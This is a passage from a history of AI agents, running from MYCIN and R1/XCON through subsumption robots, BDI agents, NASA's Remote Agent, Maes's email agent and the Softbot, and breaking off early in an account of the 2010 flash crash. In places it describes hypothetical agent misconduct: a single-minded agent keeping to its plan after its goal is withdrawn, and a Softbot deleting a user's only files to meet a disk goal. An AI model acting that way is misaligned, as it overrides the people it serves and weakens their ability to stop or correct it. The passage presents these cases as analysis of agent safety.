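Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running in a research setting and needing further evaluation. Yu and colleagues (1979) still listed doctors' acceptance, cost, legal implications and the effect on patients as open questions. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that does it well saves little effort.

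### R1, the program a company used

Checking computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) was a more suitable problem. Customers could choose from about 400 components for DEC's VAX-11/780 computer, and a typical system needed about 90. Many orders left out necessary parts. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate the work with ordinary software. In December 1978, it turned to John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University. His program R1, later renamed XCON, added missing parts to orders and drew diagrams showing where each part should go.

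R1 worked forward from the order instead of backward from a conclusion. One of its rules applied when the current task was fitting modules into a box, the next module was a certain type of terminal interface, there were enough free slots, and a few other conditions held. The rule then started a check for panel space. With enough rules like this, R1 rarely had to undo a step, so it largely avoided the search that had caused earlier programs to fail.

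| Date | Rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype that could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Special cases added |
| Mid-1980 | about 500 | Rewritten to remove redundant rules |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New abilities and corrections |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 | DEC staff took over maintenance |
| Mid-1980s | 2,500 | More computer models and components |

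In late 1979, DEC tested R1 on the company's 50 latest orders, and six experts found 12 mistakes, most of them in details that human editors didn't work out. DEC put the program into service, but from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott reports that the causes fell fairly evenly into five classes, including incorrect rules, missing rules, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. This suggests that incorrect or missing rules caused problems in roughly one order in six.

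One factory complained that R1 added the missing parts to every incomplete order. The factory preferred to build what it could while staff contacted the customer. R1 was working as its designers had intended, but they had misunderstood what the factory needed. The designers changed the program so that it also produced a plan without the added parts.

DEC set up a group of 12 people to maintain R1, and its programmers each needed about three months to learn the rule language. In *R1 And Beyond*, DEC researcher Polit says maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. The company later trained maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. The effort seems to have been worthwhile, since *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of teaching notes, reports 80,000 orders by 1986, 95 to 98% accuracy, and estimated savings of $25 million a year.

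R1 didn't need to be a better expert than MYCIN to be more useful, because DEC designed both the computers and the catalogue and could supply most of the facts R1 needed. DEC also owned the factories, where people could catch a misplaced cable before it reached a customer.

### Whether an adviser is an agent

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows that MYCIN's opening instructions to the doctor described it as "designed to advise". It couldn't order a drug. Russell and Norvig would still call it an agent, since they count questions and recommended treatments as actions. It doesn't meet Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, because it waits for a doctor to start a consultation and takes no initiative in the hospital.

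The risk depends more on what the person receiving the advice does with it. At first, the technical editor who used to configure the machines by hand supervised R1 by checking its diagrams. If that editor had begun approving every diagram without looking, R1 would have controlled the assembly line in practice, with no change to its code. ELIZA's users had already shown how readily people credit a program with judgement.

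### Brittleness and the knowledge bottleneck

In 1984, John McCarthy gave an example of what can happen when a doctor doesn't check MYCIN's advice. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of diarrhoea long before then. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too.

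Expert systems can be brittle, which means that they perform very well inside their subject but fail badly at or beyond its edge, often without any sign that they have reached it. A planner stops when it has no usable operator, but a rule-based adviser can print a confident answer because some of its rules match, even though its rules don't cover the facts that matter most.

Adding rules helps, but someone has to get them from the experts, who often can't list everything they know. R1's experts swore that they had described all the knowledge relevant to two of its subtasks, but they were wrong. McDermott concluded that experts could supply much of the missing knowledge only after they saw the program make a mistake. He was also surprised that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

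Researchers called the difficulty of turning experts' knowledge into rules the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Companies still invested about $1 billion in expert systems in 1985 alone, according to estimates that Senator cites. By the end of the decade, many customers had concluded that the systems were brittle, costly to maintain and unable to learn, and the boom collapsed. Rule processing survived as a feature of databases and other business software.

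### The dispute over Strategic Computing

While the boom was still growing, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded Shakey, proposed using the technology in war. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a programme costing about $600 million over its first five years. DARPA planned to build an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help manage battles at sea.

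DARPA's main argument was that existing military software couldn't adapt. In a recent conflict, four aircraft had approached a radar together and then split in four directions. The radar tracked the middle of the group until it lost all four, and engineers needed several days to change the software. DARPA expected expert systems to do better because people could read their reasoning and change their rules quickly. For defence against nuclear missiles, where there would be very little time, it thought that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems".

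The radar example also weakens the case for the plan. An expert system whose authors hadn't thought of the manoeuvre could have failed in the same way, and correcting it quickly would have helped only the people who survived the first failure.

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, made a similar objection in a 1984 assessment of the plan, which Computers and People (1985) also carried. They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, can act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated, so people shouldn't rely on them for decisions with devastating consequences. Their group began with researchers at Xerox who were worried about nuclear war. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, found that its members also debated whether to object on moral grounds or only technical ones. The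 technical case was easier for them to make as professionals, but it didn't settle whether they would still object if the software became reliable.

In 1985, David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's separate proposal for a shield against Soviet missiles, and published his reasons. He argued that large programs become trustworthy only after long use, during which people find and correct errors. The shield's software would have to work in its first real battle, with no time for repairs, against weapons and decoys whose behaviour its designers could only guess. A limited set of tests could not show that it would work, because one wrong instruction can cause a total failure in a case very close to those that passed. Parnas thought expert systems would make the problem worse, since rules taken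 from human experts tend to be incomplete and inconsistent.

Defenders replied that the critics had assumed a badly designed system. The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, argued that the software was feasible if designers divided the shield into loosely connected parts that could keep working when others failed. Some cited the telephone network as proof that huge distributed systems can be reliable. Two panel members, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, debated Parnas and Weizenbaum at MIT that autumn. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* covers the debate. A July 1985 review of DARPA's broader programme, *Strategic computing at DARPA*, judged it ambitious and perhaps overscheduled "but basically sound".

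Dividing the system would have helped with broken parts, but not with an attack that none of its designers had foreseen. Simulated attacks include only the tactics that somebody has thought of. The telephone network, by contrast, had decades of daily use in which engineers could find its faults. R1's history supports Parnas, because it passed a formal test and then needed months of error reports from its users. Engineers could not collect such reports from a nuclear war.

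DARPA's programme lasted ten years and cost about $1 billion, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. The United States never built the shield that Reagan had proposed, so the test of its software that the two sides had argued about never took place.

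## Robots without plans and programs with beliefs and intentions

R1 did not have to work quickly because a customer's order did not change while the program processed it. But when a robot works among people, its surroundings can change while it plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, pointed out that most planning programs relied on the world staying the same until the plan was ready. Even those that checked their plans along the way, as Shakey's did, relied on it staying the same while they replanned.

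Theorists had also shown that the combinatorial explosion affects planning in general. According to Bryson's *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, these results pushed researchers toward reactive systems, which monitor their surroundings constantly and respond at once. Some researchers built robots that did almost no planning. Others kept plans but limited how often a program reconsidered them.

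### A robot built in layers

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, says the typical robot of the mid-1980s had a sensing system that built a model of the world, a planning system and an execution system. Such a robot could do nothing until its builders had finished all three. At MIT, Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the work by behaviour instead. The bottom layer kept the robot from touching objects, the next made it wander, and the third made it explore. Each layer and those below it formed a complete control system, so Brooks could debug one layer and then add another on top without changing it. He called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, part of a lower layer's job.

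The robot was about 17 inches wide and 30 inches tall, with a ring of twelve sonar range finders. Its software consisted of small modules that sent each other short messages. The modules had no shared memory and no central controller.

In the bottom layer, a sonar module made a rough map of nearby obstacles. Another module treated each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that fell with the square of the distance, and added up the pushes. If the total was large enough, a module called "runaway" moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. A separate module, "collide", halted the robot if it detected anything straight ahead.

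The second layer contained both "wander", which picked a new heading every ten seconds or so, and "avoid", which adjusted that heading by adding forces:

direction of travel = pull toward the chosen heading + sum of the pushes from obstacles

Suppose "wander" picks north and there is a box to the northeast. The repulsive force from the box points southwest, so adding it to the chosen heading turns the robot somewhat west of north, and it passes to the west of the box. At half the distance, the force would be four times as strong and the robot would turn further. "Avoid" sends the adjusted heading toward the motors, and for a fixed time this message replaces any from "runaway". The rest of the bottom layer keeps running, so "collide" can still halt the robot if somebody steps in front of it.

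With only the bottom layer, the robot moved to an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. It ran for hours without a collision, although Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly".

A third layer looked for corridors of free space and steered the robot along them. Sometimes a sonar error put the goal behind a wall. The attraction to the goal and the repulsion from the wall then nearly cancelled out, and the robot stopped. After a few seconds, a module that detected idleness started a search for a new goal.

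Builders could test each layer and predict fairly well how the robot would respond to a nearby obstacle, but it was harder to predict what several layers would do together. When the robot stopped at the wall, it had no stored statement that explained why. To find the reason, a person would have had to work out the balance of forces from the sonar readings, the modules' settings and the timing of their messages, some of which regularly got lost. The herding also meant that anyone who could walk up to the robot could decide where it went.

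### The argument against representation

Brooks drew a much broader conclusion in "Intelligence without representation", which appeared in 1991 after circulating for several years. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution needed about three billion years to get from single cells to animals that move and sense well, and far less time to add reasoning and language. Moving and sensing are therefore probably the hard part of intelligence.
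2. AI researchers skip the hard part when they give a program a tidy description of the world. Deciding what belongs in the description takes much of the intelligence, and a person has already done it.
3. A robot that can look again whenever it needs to has little use for a stored description, which may be out of date. It can use the world as its own model.
4. Engineers can build complete creatures on this principle, testing each layer in the real world before adding the next.

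He concluded that representations are the wrong building blocks for most of an intelligent system and that adding layers to simple creatures is a better route to human-level intelligence.

The second premise describes earlier systems well. SRI painted Shakey's boxes so that its sensors could detect them, and MYCIN worked from facts that a doctor had already picked out. The first premise is weaker, because the time evolution took to produce an ability may be a poor guide to how hard that ability is to engineer. The only evidence for the fourth premise came from robots with very simple abilities, and critics focused on whether the method would work for anything more complicated.

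Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed that a creature could do a surprising amount without concepts, but doubted that most of human life could be managed this way. He argued that sensing is enough only when the present scene contains the information needed to choose an action and that action won't cause irreversible trouble later. A jigsaw puzzle meets these conditions because a piece either fits or doesn't, and placing one correctly never gets in the way of placing another.

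When someone makes tea for guests, pouring and stirring may need only good reflexes, but they have to remember how many guests there are and put out enough cups before starting. Kirsh often drove home without much thought, but choosing between the highway and a boulevard meant comparing journeys that hadn't happened yet. His other examples included predicting what other people will do, preparing for dangers beyond the range of the senses, and following a new recipe.

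Brooks's robots had some memory. Modules could store data, and the third layer tracked how far the robot had travelled. The 1986 design also reserved higher layers for building maps and making plans. Kirsh pointed out that if any signal that varies reliably with something in the world counts as a representation, the robots contained many. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that they had as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that what Brooks really rejected was central control. This fits the 1986 robot better than Brooks's own slogan does. But it doesn't answer Kirsh's objection, because someone would still have to show that modules without central control can organise a tea party.

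Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots* also objected to the use of robots, and proposed studying complete agents in operating systems and databases instead. These are also real environments, and experiments in them are much cheaper.

Layered control worked well for jobs that need little foresight. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, and the early models cleaned floors without making a map.

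### Intentions as a way to save thought

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, had been working on how people with limited time manage to act sensibly. In a 1987 book, he argued that an intention is more than a combination of beliefs and desires. Someone who merely wants to attend a meeting may keep weighing it against other ways to spend the afternoon, while someone who intends to go has stopped comparing the options. They have to work out how to get there, but they can ignore options that would make them miss it and plan the rest of the day on the assumption that they will be there.

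Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this idea into a design for a program. One component proposes ways to carry out the agent's existing plans, and another proposes new options when the surroundings change. A filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, so the agent has to weigh only the rest carefully. An override lets a conflicting option through if it meets conditions set in advance, such as a large saving. Plans can also stay incomplete, so an agent can set off to buy a book before deciding whether to pay by card.

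The hard part is deciding when the override should apply. The paper's example is Rosie, an imaginary robot that has arrived to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer terminal:

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was it the right policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes: it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No: the small gain isn't worth the time spent deciding |
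| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, then replaces it anyway | No: the thinking changes nothing |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one Rosie brought | Keeps to the plan | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better and easy to compare | Keeps to the plan | No: a quick comparison would have paid |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | Keeps to the plan | Yes |

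No override can get every such case right, because Rosie can't know whether reconsidering is worthwhile without doing the thinking that the filter is supposed to save. Designers can only choose which mistakes to accept. If tubes are expensive, it may make sense for Rosie to reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, even though this will sometimes waste time.

### Bold and cautious agents

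*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulation for testing such choices. In it, a robot moves around a grid and tries to fill holes with tiles while the holes and other objects appear and disappear. Experimenters can adjust the robot and how fast its world changes.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation, in which an agent scored points by reaching holes before they vanished. They measured the agent's effectiveness as the share of available points it scored. A bold agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. The agent couldn't move while it was planning.

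Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because bold agents kept heading for holes that no longer existed. Faster planning also favoured caution. Kinny and Georgeff then tried agents that normally kept to their plans but reconsidered when the target vanished or a nearer hole appeared. This worked better than boldness alone and closely resembles the override that Bratman and colleagues had proposed.

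Any agent that needs time to think faces the same trade-off as an agent in Tileworld, though scores from a toy world are little help in deciding how often an air traffic program should reconsider. A bold agent is also easier to predict, because someone who knows its plan knows what it will do next, but it is more likely to continue with a plan that no longer makes sense.

### From possible worlds to a working loop

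A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores what it takes to be true, what it wants and which plans it has committed to. One of the first was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed at SRI in the 1980s. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe the loop that such a system repeats:

1. Read the queue of new events and list the options they suggest.
2. Choose some of the options and add them to the intentions.
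3. Carry out an action if an intention calls for one now.
4. Add new outside events to the queue.
5. Drop desires and intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

PRS selects plans from a library that people write in advance, whereas STRIPS searched for each plan from scratch. Each plan in the library has an event that triggers it, a precondition, and a body of actions and subgoals. For example, a plan for managing an aircraft might start when the aircraft is running late, require that the aircraft isn't already at full speed, and contain an instruction to speed up. When a plan includes a subgoal, PRS finds another plan for it and places that plan on top of the first in a stack. A person can read the stack to see which larger goal each action serves. But the agent may have no suitable plan for a situation that the library's writers didn't anticipate.

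Rao and Georgeff also gave beliefs, desires and intentions a precise meaning. Their theory uses possible worlds, each of which is a tree of futures that the agent might bring about through its choices. Suppose an aircraft doesn't know whether the wind ahead is light or strong. That gives two worlds, and each contains every route and speed the aircraft could choose. In a simplified version of their example, the three attitudes keep different parts of these trees:

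- The belief worlds contain all the choices that the agent considers possible.
- The desire worlds keep only the choices that get the aircraft to the airport at the assigned time.
- The intention worlds keep only the best of those, such as the ones that use the least fuel.

The agent believes a statement if it is true in all its belief worlds. Here it believes that the wind is light or strong, but it doesn't believe that the wind is light. Axioms rule out certain combinations. For example, under the axiom BEL(p) → ¬BEL(¬p), an agent can't believe both p and its negation. Another possible rule, called strong realism, allows an agent to desire only what it believes to be an option. Rao and Georgeff didn't think a single set of axioms suited every agent, so they described a family of systems from which designers could choose.

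Some of these systems also distinguish what an agent intends from what it expects to happen. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may expect pain without intending it, even though the filling will hurt. The distinction helps explain what an agent is doing, but it gives no reason to think that the agent will avoid side effects it doesn't intend.

Designers can choose how firmly an agent holds to its intentions. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intentions. A single-minded agent gives up an intention when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. An open-minded agent also gives up an intention when its desires change. This choice affects how easily people can stop an agent, since withdrawing a goal may not make a single-minded agent drop its plan for achieving it.

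If designers know how the environment changes, they can use the logic to check whether an agent with a given commitment strategy will behave as required. But a proof about the logic doesn't automatically apply to the running program. Reasoning in the full logic could take an unlimited amount of time, so PRS and its successor dMARS stored only simple facts about the present, with no "if" or "or" statements.

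Rao and Georgeff's main example was OASIS, an air traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995. It had an agent for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind and choosing the landing order, with up to 70 or 80 running at once. The agent that chose the landing order was single-minded, meaning that it kept the order unless it believed the next aircraft could no longer land on time. A change in the wind alone didn't make it choose a new one. OASIS received live radar data, but it ran in parallel with normal operations and sent its directions to human flow controllers.

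The readable plans also made systems easier to change. Rao and Georgeff report that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in an air-combat simulation cut the time needed to change pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day.

### Remote Agent takes control

NASA gave a symbolic agent much more direct authority in May 1999, when Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, call the mission the first operational use of AI in space flight. Remote Agent had three parts:

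- The Planner and Scheduler turned mission goals into a flexible sequence of tasks that fitted the available resources.
- The Smart Executive carried out the plan by commanding the spacecraft's systems. It ran several tasks at once and responded when a condition that one of them needed no longer held.
- Livingstone monitored the spacecraft, diagnosed failures and suggested recoveries to the Executive.

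Remote Agent combined deliberate planning with faster reactions, like the three-layer robots that Gat described. Those robots ran a slow planner, a sequencer and fast control loops side by side. NASA also limited Remote Agent's authority. A single command from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection could disable it completely.

Remote Agent took over on the morning of Monday 17 May. It had achieved 70% of its objectives by 7 a.m. on Tuesday, when the team noticed that it had failed to carry out a command. The Executive was stuck, although the spacecraft and the rest of the software were working normally. The team gathered what information it could, stopped the experiment, and found the fault by late afternoon. On Friday, Remote Agent completed the remaining 30% of its objectives in a new six-hour run. Engineers had written a patch, but mission managers chose not to send it because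 it had been tested too little and the fault was very unlikely to recur.

The problem was a deadlock in which two concurrent parts of the Executive were each waiting for an event that only the other could provide. It required very unlikely timing and had never occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests.

Researchers at NASA Ames had found a fault of the same form two years earlier, in another part of the Executive. They used SPIN, a model checker, which is a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified model of some software. If a required property fails, SPIN prints the sequence of steps that led to the failure. The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp code to a 500-line model. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about a week. They found five errors, including one in a background process that was supposed to notice when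 a condition that a task relied on had failed:

1. The process checks the spacecraft's conditions and finds no problem.
2. It checks whether anything has changed in the meantime. Nothing has, so it prepares to sleep until the next change.
3. Before it goes to sleep, a condition fails and triggers the wake-up signal.
4. The process misses the signal and goes to sleep, so the failure goes unnoticed.

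The researchers suggested preventing interruptions between the check in step 2 and going to sleep. The code that failed in flight lacked the same kind of protection, but the 1997 study hadn't covered that code.

After the failure, Havelund and colleagues tested whether model checking could have found the flight fault too, working without contact with the engineers who were debugging it. According to slides by Pecheur, one of the researchers, one group picked out suspicious sections of code over a weekend, and another modelled them in Java and checked the models. They found the fault, and Pecheur concluded that testing alone is not enough for errors of this kind.

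That conclusion seems right, but model checking covers every order of events only within the model. The researchers had simplified the Lisp code informally, so they acknowledged that their model might have left out some errors. The flight also suggests an easier precaution. Once somebody had found the missing protection in one place, it would have been worth searching the rest of the Executive for the same pattern.

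Remote Agent worked from explicit goals and plans, which engineers could inspect much more easily than the balance of forces in Brooks's robot. But they couldn't find this fault by inspecting the plan, because the error was in the ordinary code that made tasks wait and wake up. The team could investigate that code from the ground because the Executive's low-level commands still worked.

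## Software that acts for people, alone and in groups

The engineers who used Remote Agent had built it and could disable it with one command. In the same decade, other researchers were building agents for people who couldn't program. Such a software agent runs on a computer network and acts there with its user's authority. It may read the user's mail, delete files or send messages in the user's name. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, compared it to a travel agent and defined it as "someone who acts on your behalf".

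Pattie Maes, who built such agents at the MIT Media Lab, thought ordinary computers needed too much attention because they did nothing until somebody clicked or typed. In *Intelligent Software*, she expected people to have many "digital proxies" working in different places at once, some with authority to shop.

### An assistant that learns by watching

In a 1994 article summarised in Brandeis University's *Agents*, Maes posed two problems. An agent needs the knowledge to decide when and how to help, and the user has to feel comfortable letting it. Users could write rules for their own agents, but then they had to spot each opportunity for an agent to help and keep the rules up to date. Engineers could supply the knowledge instead, as they had for expert systems, but that took a lot of work and the result didn't fit individual habits. Maes's agents learned from the user's actions, corrections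 and deliberate examples, and by querying other users' agents.

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) explains how an email agent did this. The agent stored each message as a list of features, such as the sender and the words in the subject line, along with what the user did with the message. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar stored ones, perhaps five, and predicted an action from them. Features that had predicted the user's past actions well counted for more.

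The agent then calculated its confidence in the prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/N

Here N is the number of stored messages the agent consulted. Of those within a set distance, the user took the predicted action on n₁ and a different action on n₂, and d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the nearest message of each kind. Suppose the user filed four of the five messages in a project folder, the nearest at distance 0.2, and deleted the fifth, at distance 0.5. The confidence is (1 − 0.05/0.5) × 5/5 = 0.9. If the agent has seen only one similar message and no conflicting action, the first factor counts as 1 and the second is 1/5, so the confidence is 0.2.

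The agent suggested an action when its confidence exceeded a "tell-me" threshold. When its confidence exceeded a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and added the action to a report that the user could inspect. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action. If the do-it threshold was 0.8 for filing and 0.95 for deleting, an agent with a confidence of 0.9 would file a message without asking but would only suggest deleting one.

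This gave users time to learn how the agent made decisions before it did much alone. The agent could also justify a suggestion by showing the earlier messages it had relied on. But the confidence figure measures how consistently the user has acted in similar cases, not how bad a mistake would be. If somebody always deletes a company's newsletters, the agent may, with high confidence, delete the one that announces a product recall. The user has to think of that possibility when setting the threshold.

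In 1995 remarks collected by Elon University, Maes accepted that agents "will always make mistakes", as human assistants do. *Intelligent Software* left open whether users should be responsible for what their agents do, and whether an agent should automate its owner's bad habits.

### The Internet Softbot

Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld at the University of Washington gave their agent a planner instead. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes this agent, the Internet Softbot (short for "software robot"). It acted by running commands that did things like send mail and copy files, and it gathered information by running others that looked up people or listed files. The user filled in a form to specify a goal, and the Softbot worked out which commands would achieve it.

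In one example, a user asks the Softbot to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). Even if the Softbot has a record of one Mitchell there, there may be others, so it runs a command that lists every Mitchell at CMU and asks the user to choose if there are several. Then it looks for an email address and plans the delivery. If the user had left out CMU, the Softbot would have asked for a workplace or city first, because searching the whole Internet for Mitchells would have been impractical.

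Unlike STRIPS, the Softbot could gather information while planning. People still had to supply descriptions of every command and extensive rules to guide its search. It rarely ran for more than a few days before it needed rebooting.

### A first law for software

A planner that finds its own way to a goal may cause harm in reaching it. If a user asked the Softbot to reduce disk use below 90%, it could delete the user's only copies of some research papers, and the plan would still be correct because it would achieve the goal.

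*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which outranks its duty to obey orders. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a score for how good each outcome is, but finding the best plan could then mean examining every possible plan. They proposed two simpler kinds of constraint, "dont-disturb" and "restore".

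A dont-disturb constraint names a condition that the agent must not make false. In slightly plainer notation, their rule for files is:

dont-disturb(on-tape(f) ∨ exists(f))

This means every file f must either have a backup on tape or still exist. Formally, if W₀ is the world at the start and Wⱼ is the world after action j, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) when every instance of C that is true in W₀ is also true in every Wⱼ. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed before it started. Two such constraints also can't contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

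Suppose the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex, which has no backup. Before adding this action to the plan, it compares the action's effects with each constraint and finds the conflict. It then has four possible responses:

- Disavow the harm, if the effect was already true at the start. This fails because paper.tex exists.
- Confront it, if the action is harmful only under some condition that the agent can prevent. This fails because deleting a file always removes it.
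- Evade it by satisfying the constraint in another way. The agent can copy paper.tex to tape and then delete it.
- Refuse the action and look for another way to free up space.

If the agent can't find a safe plan, it refuses the user's request. Each check takes time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint, but the search for a safe plan may take longer.

A restore constraint lets the agent change something temporarily. Under restore(compressed(f)), an agent that uncompresses old mail to search it must compress it again afterwards. The planner first finds a safe way to achieve the user's goal and then adds steps to restore what it changed. If it can't restore something, it leaves it changed, because the user's goal takes priority. Since it adds these steps last, it may miss a different plan that would have needed no restoration.

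The main difficulty is that somebody has to list the harms in advance, and that list, like the list of conditions in the qualification problem, is never complete. The rule above protects a file's existence, so an agent could obey it while erasing all the text inside paper.tex. A user could add a rule about contents, but the agent might still mail the paper to a rival. Forbidding every change would prevent harm, but it would also stop the agent from doing anything useful.

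Some harms are also matters of degree. Weld and Etzioni pointed out that making an omelette requires breaking some eggs. Finding the plan that breaks the fewest may again require comparing every plan. They also considered an agent that stops its user from causing harm, but thought people would find it extremely annoying. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working.

Weld and Etzioni's method assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about the starting state, that its actions had predictable effects, and that nothing else changed the world. None of this was true on the Internet, where the Softbot worked. They listed weakening these assumptions as the most important open problem. When they described the Softbot that July, they had not yet implemented their safety ideas.

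### A round of bidding

Researchers were working on groups of cooperating programs well before the web. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) proposed a way for networked computers, called nodes, to share work without a central controller. A node with a task advertises it, suitable idle nodes bid, and the advertising node awards the contract. The winner can then divide the task and advertise the parts.

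Smith's example comes from a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some nodes have sensors but little computing power, while others can process signals but can't sense anything. One round goes like this:

1. Node 25, which needs sensor data, announces contract 22-3-1. It gives its own position and says that bidders must have sensors and be in area A. Bids must list the bidder's position and sensors, and the deadline is 17:30 on 28 February 1979.
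2. Node 42 checks that it is eligible and compares announcements from several managers, the nodes that hand out tasks. It prefers the nearest, which is easiest to communicate with, and waits until just before the deadline in case a nearer one appears.
3. Node 42 bids, giving its position and three sensors: S1 and S2, both of type S, and T1, of type T.
4. Node 25 compares the bids, looking for a good spread of positions and sensor types. It awards node 42 a contract to supply data from S1 and S2 only.

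Both sides choose, and they can use different criteria. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this and advertise the task again. Bids are binding, so a node that wins several contracts queues them, and an urgent task may wait behind a trivial one. Smith accepted this because letting nodes refuse awards would require more messages. The method works best when a problem divides into fairly independent parts.

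It also depends on honest bids, because nothing in the round above checks whether node 42 has sensor S1. Trusting bids was reasonable in a network whose nodes shared one purpose, but a company's agent bidding for a stranger's business might have a reason to exaggerate.

### Shared languages and the Semantic Web

Agents from different builders also needed a common language. In 1996, companies and researchers founded the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which published standards for messages. Each FIPA message has a label for its purpose, such as "request" or "inform", and identifies its sender, its receiver and the vocabulary of its content. In FIPA's version of the Contract Net, the manager sends a call for proposals, then accepts or rejects the proposals it receives.

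FIPA defined these labels using the attitudes of belief-desire-intention agents. An agent that sends an "inform" message is supposed to believe the content and intend the receiver to believe it too. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that an outsider can't check what another company's program believes. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create, so that others could check whether the sender kept them.

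In 2001, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, published an ambitious plan for agents on the open web in *Scientific American* with James Hendler and Ora Lassila. The article opens with a brother and sister who need to arrange physical therapy for their mother. The sister's agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, finds well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the mother's insurance covers, and matches the clinics' open appointments to the family's schedules. The brother dislikes the first plan because it means driving across town in rush hour, so his agent searches again with stricter limits.

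For this to work, clinics and insurers would have to publish facts in a form that programs could interpret. The resulting network, called the Semantic Web, would use simple statements, each linking a subject to a value through a named relation. Shared vocabularies called ontologies would define the terms. An ontology might state, for example, that every physical therapist is a healthcare provider.

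### Why the agents stayed off the open web

Parts of this vision came true, and many sites now label prices, recipes and events so that search engines can display them. But the general-purpose personal agent that negotiates with other people's agents did not spread on the open web, and Etzioni and Weld had identified some of the obstacles by 1995. Somebody had to write a description of each new service before the Softbot could use it. Mobile agents could visit only sites that ran special software for them, and few sites did.

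Incentives were probably a bigger obstacle. A clinic had little reason to label its appointments for agents when hardly anybody used them, and without labeled data, developers had little reason to build the agents. The writer Cory Doctorow pointed out in 2001 that labels could also be false, because sellers benefit from misleading descriptions. Some companies didn't want automated visitors at all. In 2000, eBay obtained a court order against Bidder's Edge, whose software collected eBay's auction listings so that people could compare them with those on other sites.

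Web search was also an easier alternative. Etzioni and Weld had expected keyword search to become unsatisfactory as the web grew, because it would return more irrelevant results. Google ranked pages by the links between them, which made search good enough for most purposes without site owners having to label anything, so people could find the clinic themselves and telephone it.

### The flash crash

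Programs with different owners did come to interact on a large scale in financial markets. Financial firms developed these trading programs outside agent research, to carry out orders and profit from small price movements. The programs had no negotiation protocol or model of one another's intentions, but they still fit Franklin and Graesser's idea of an agent because their trades changed the market data they read next.

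On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their staff's findings that September. These findings are part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). According to the executive summary, reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% within minutes.

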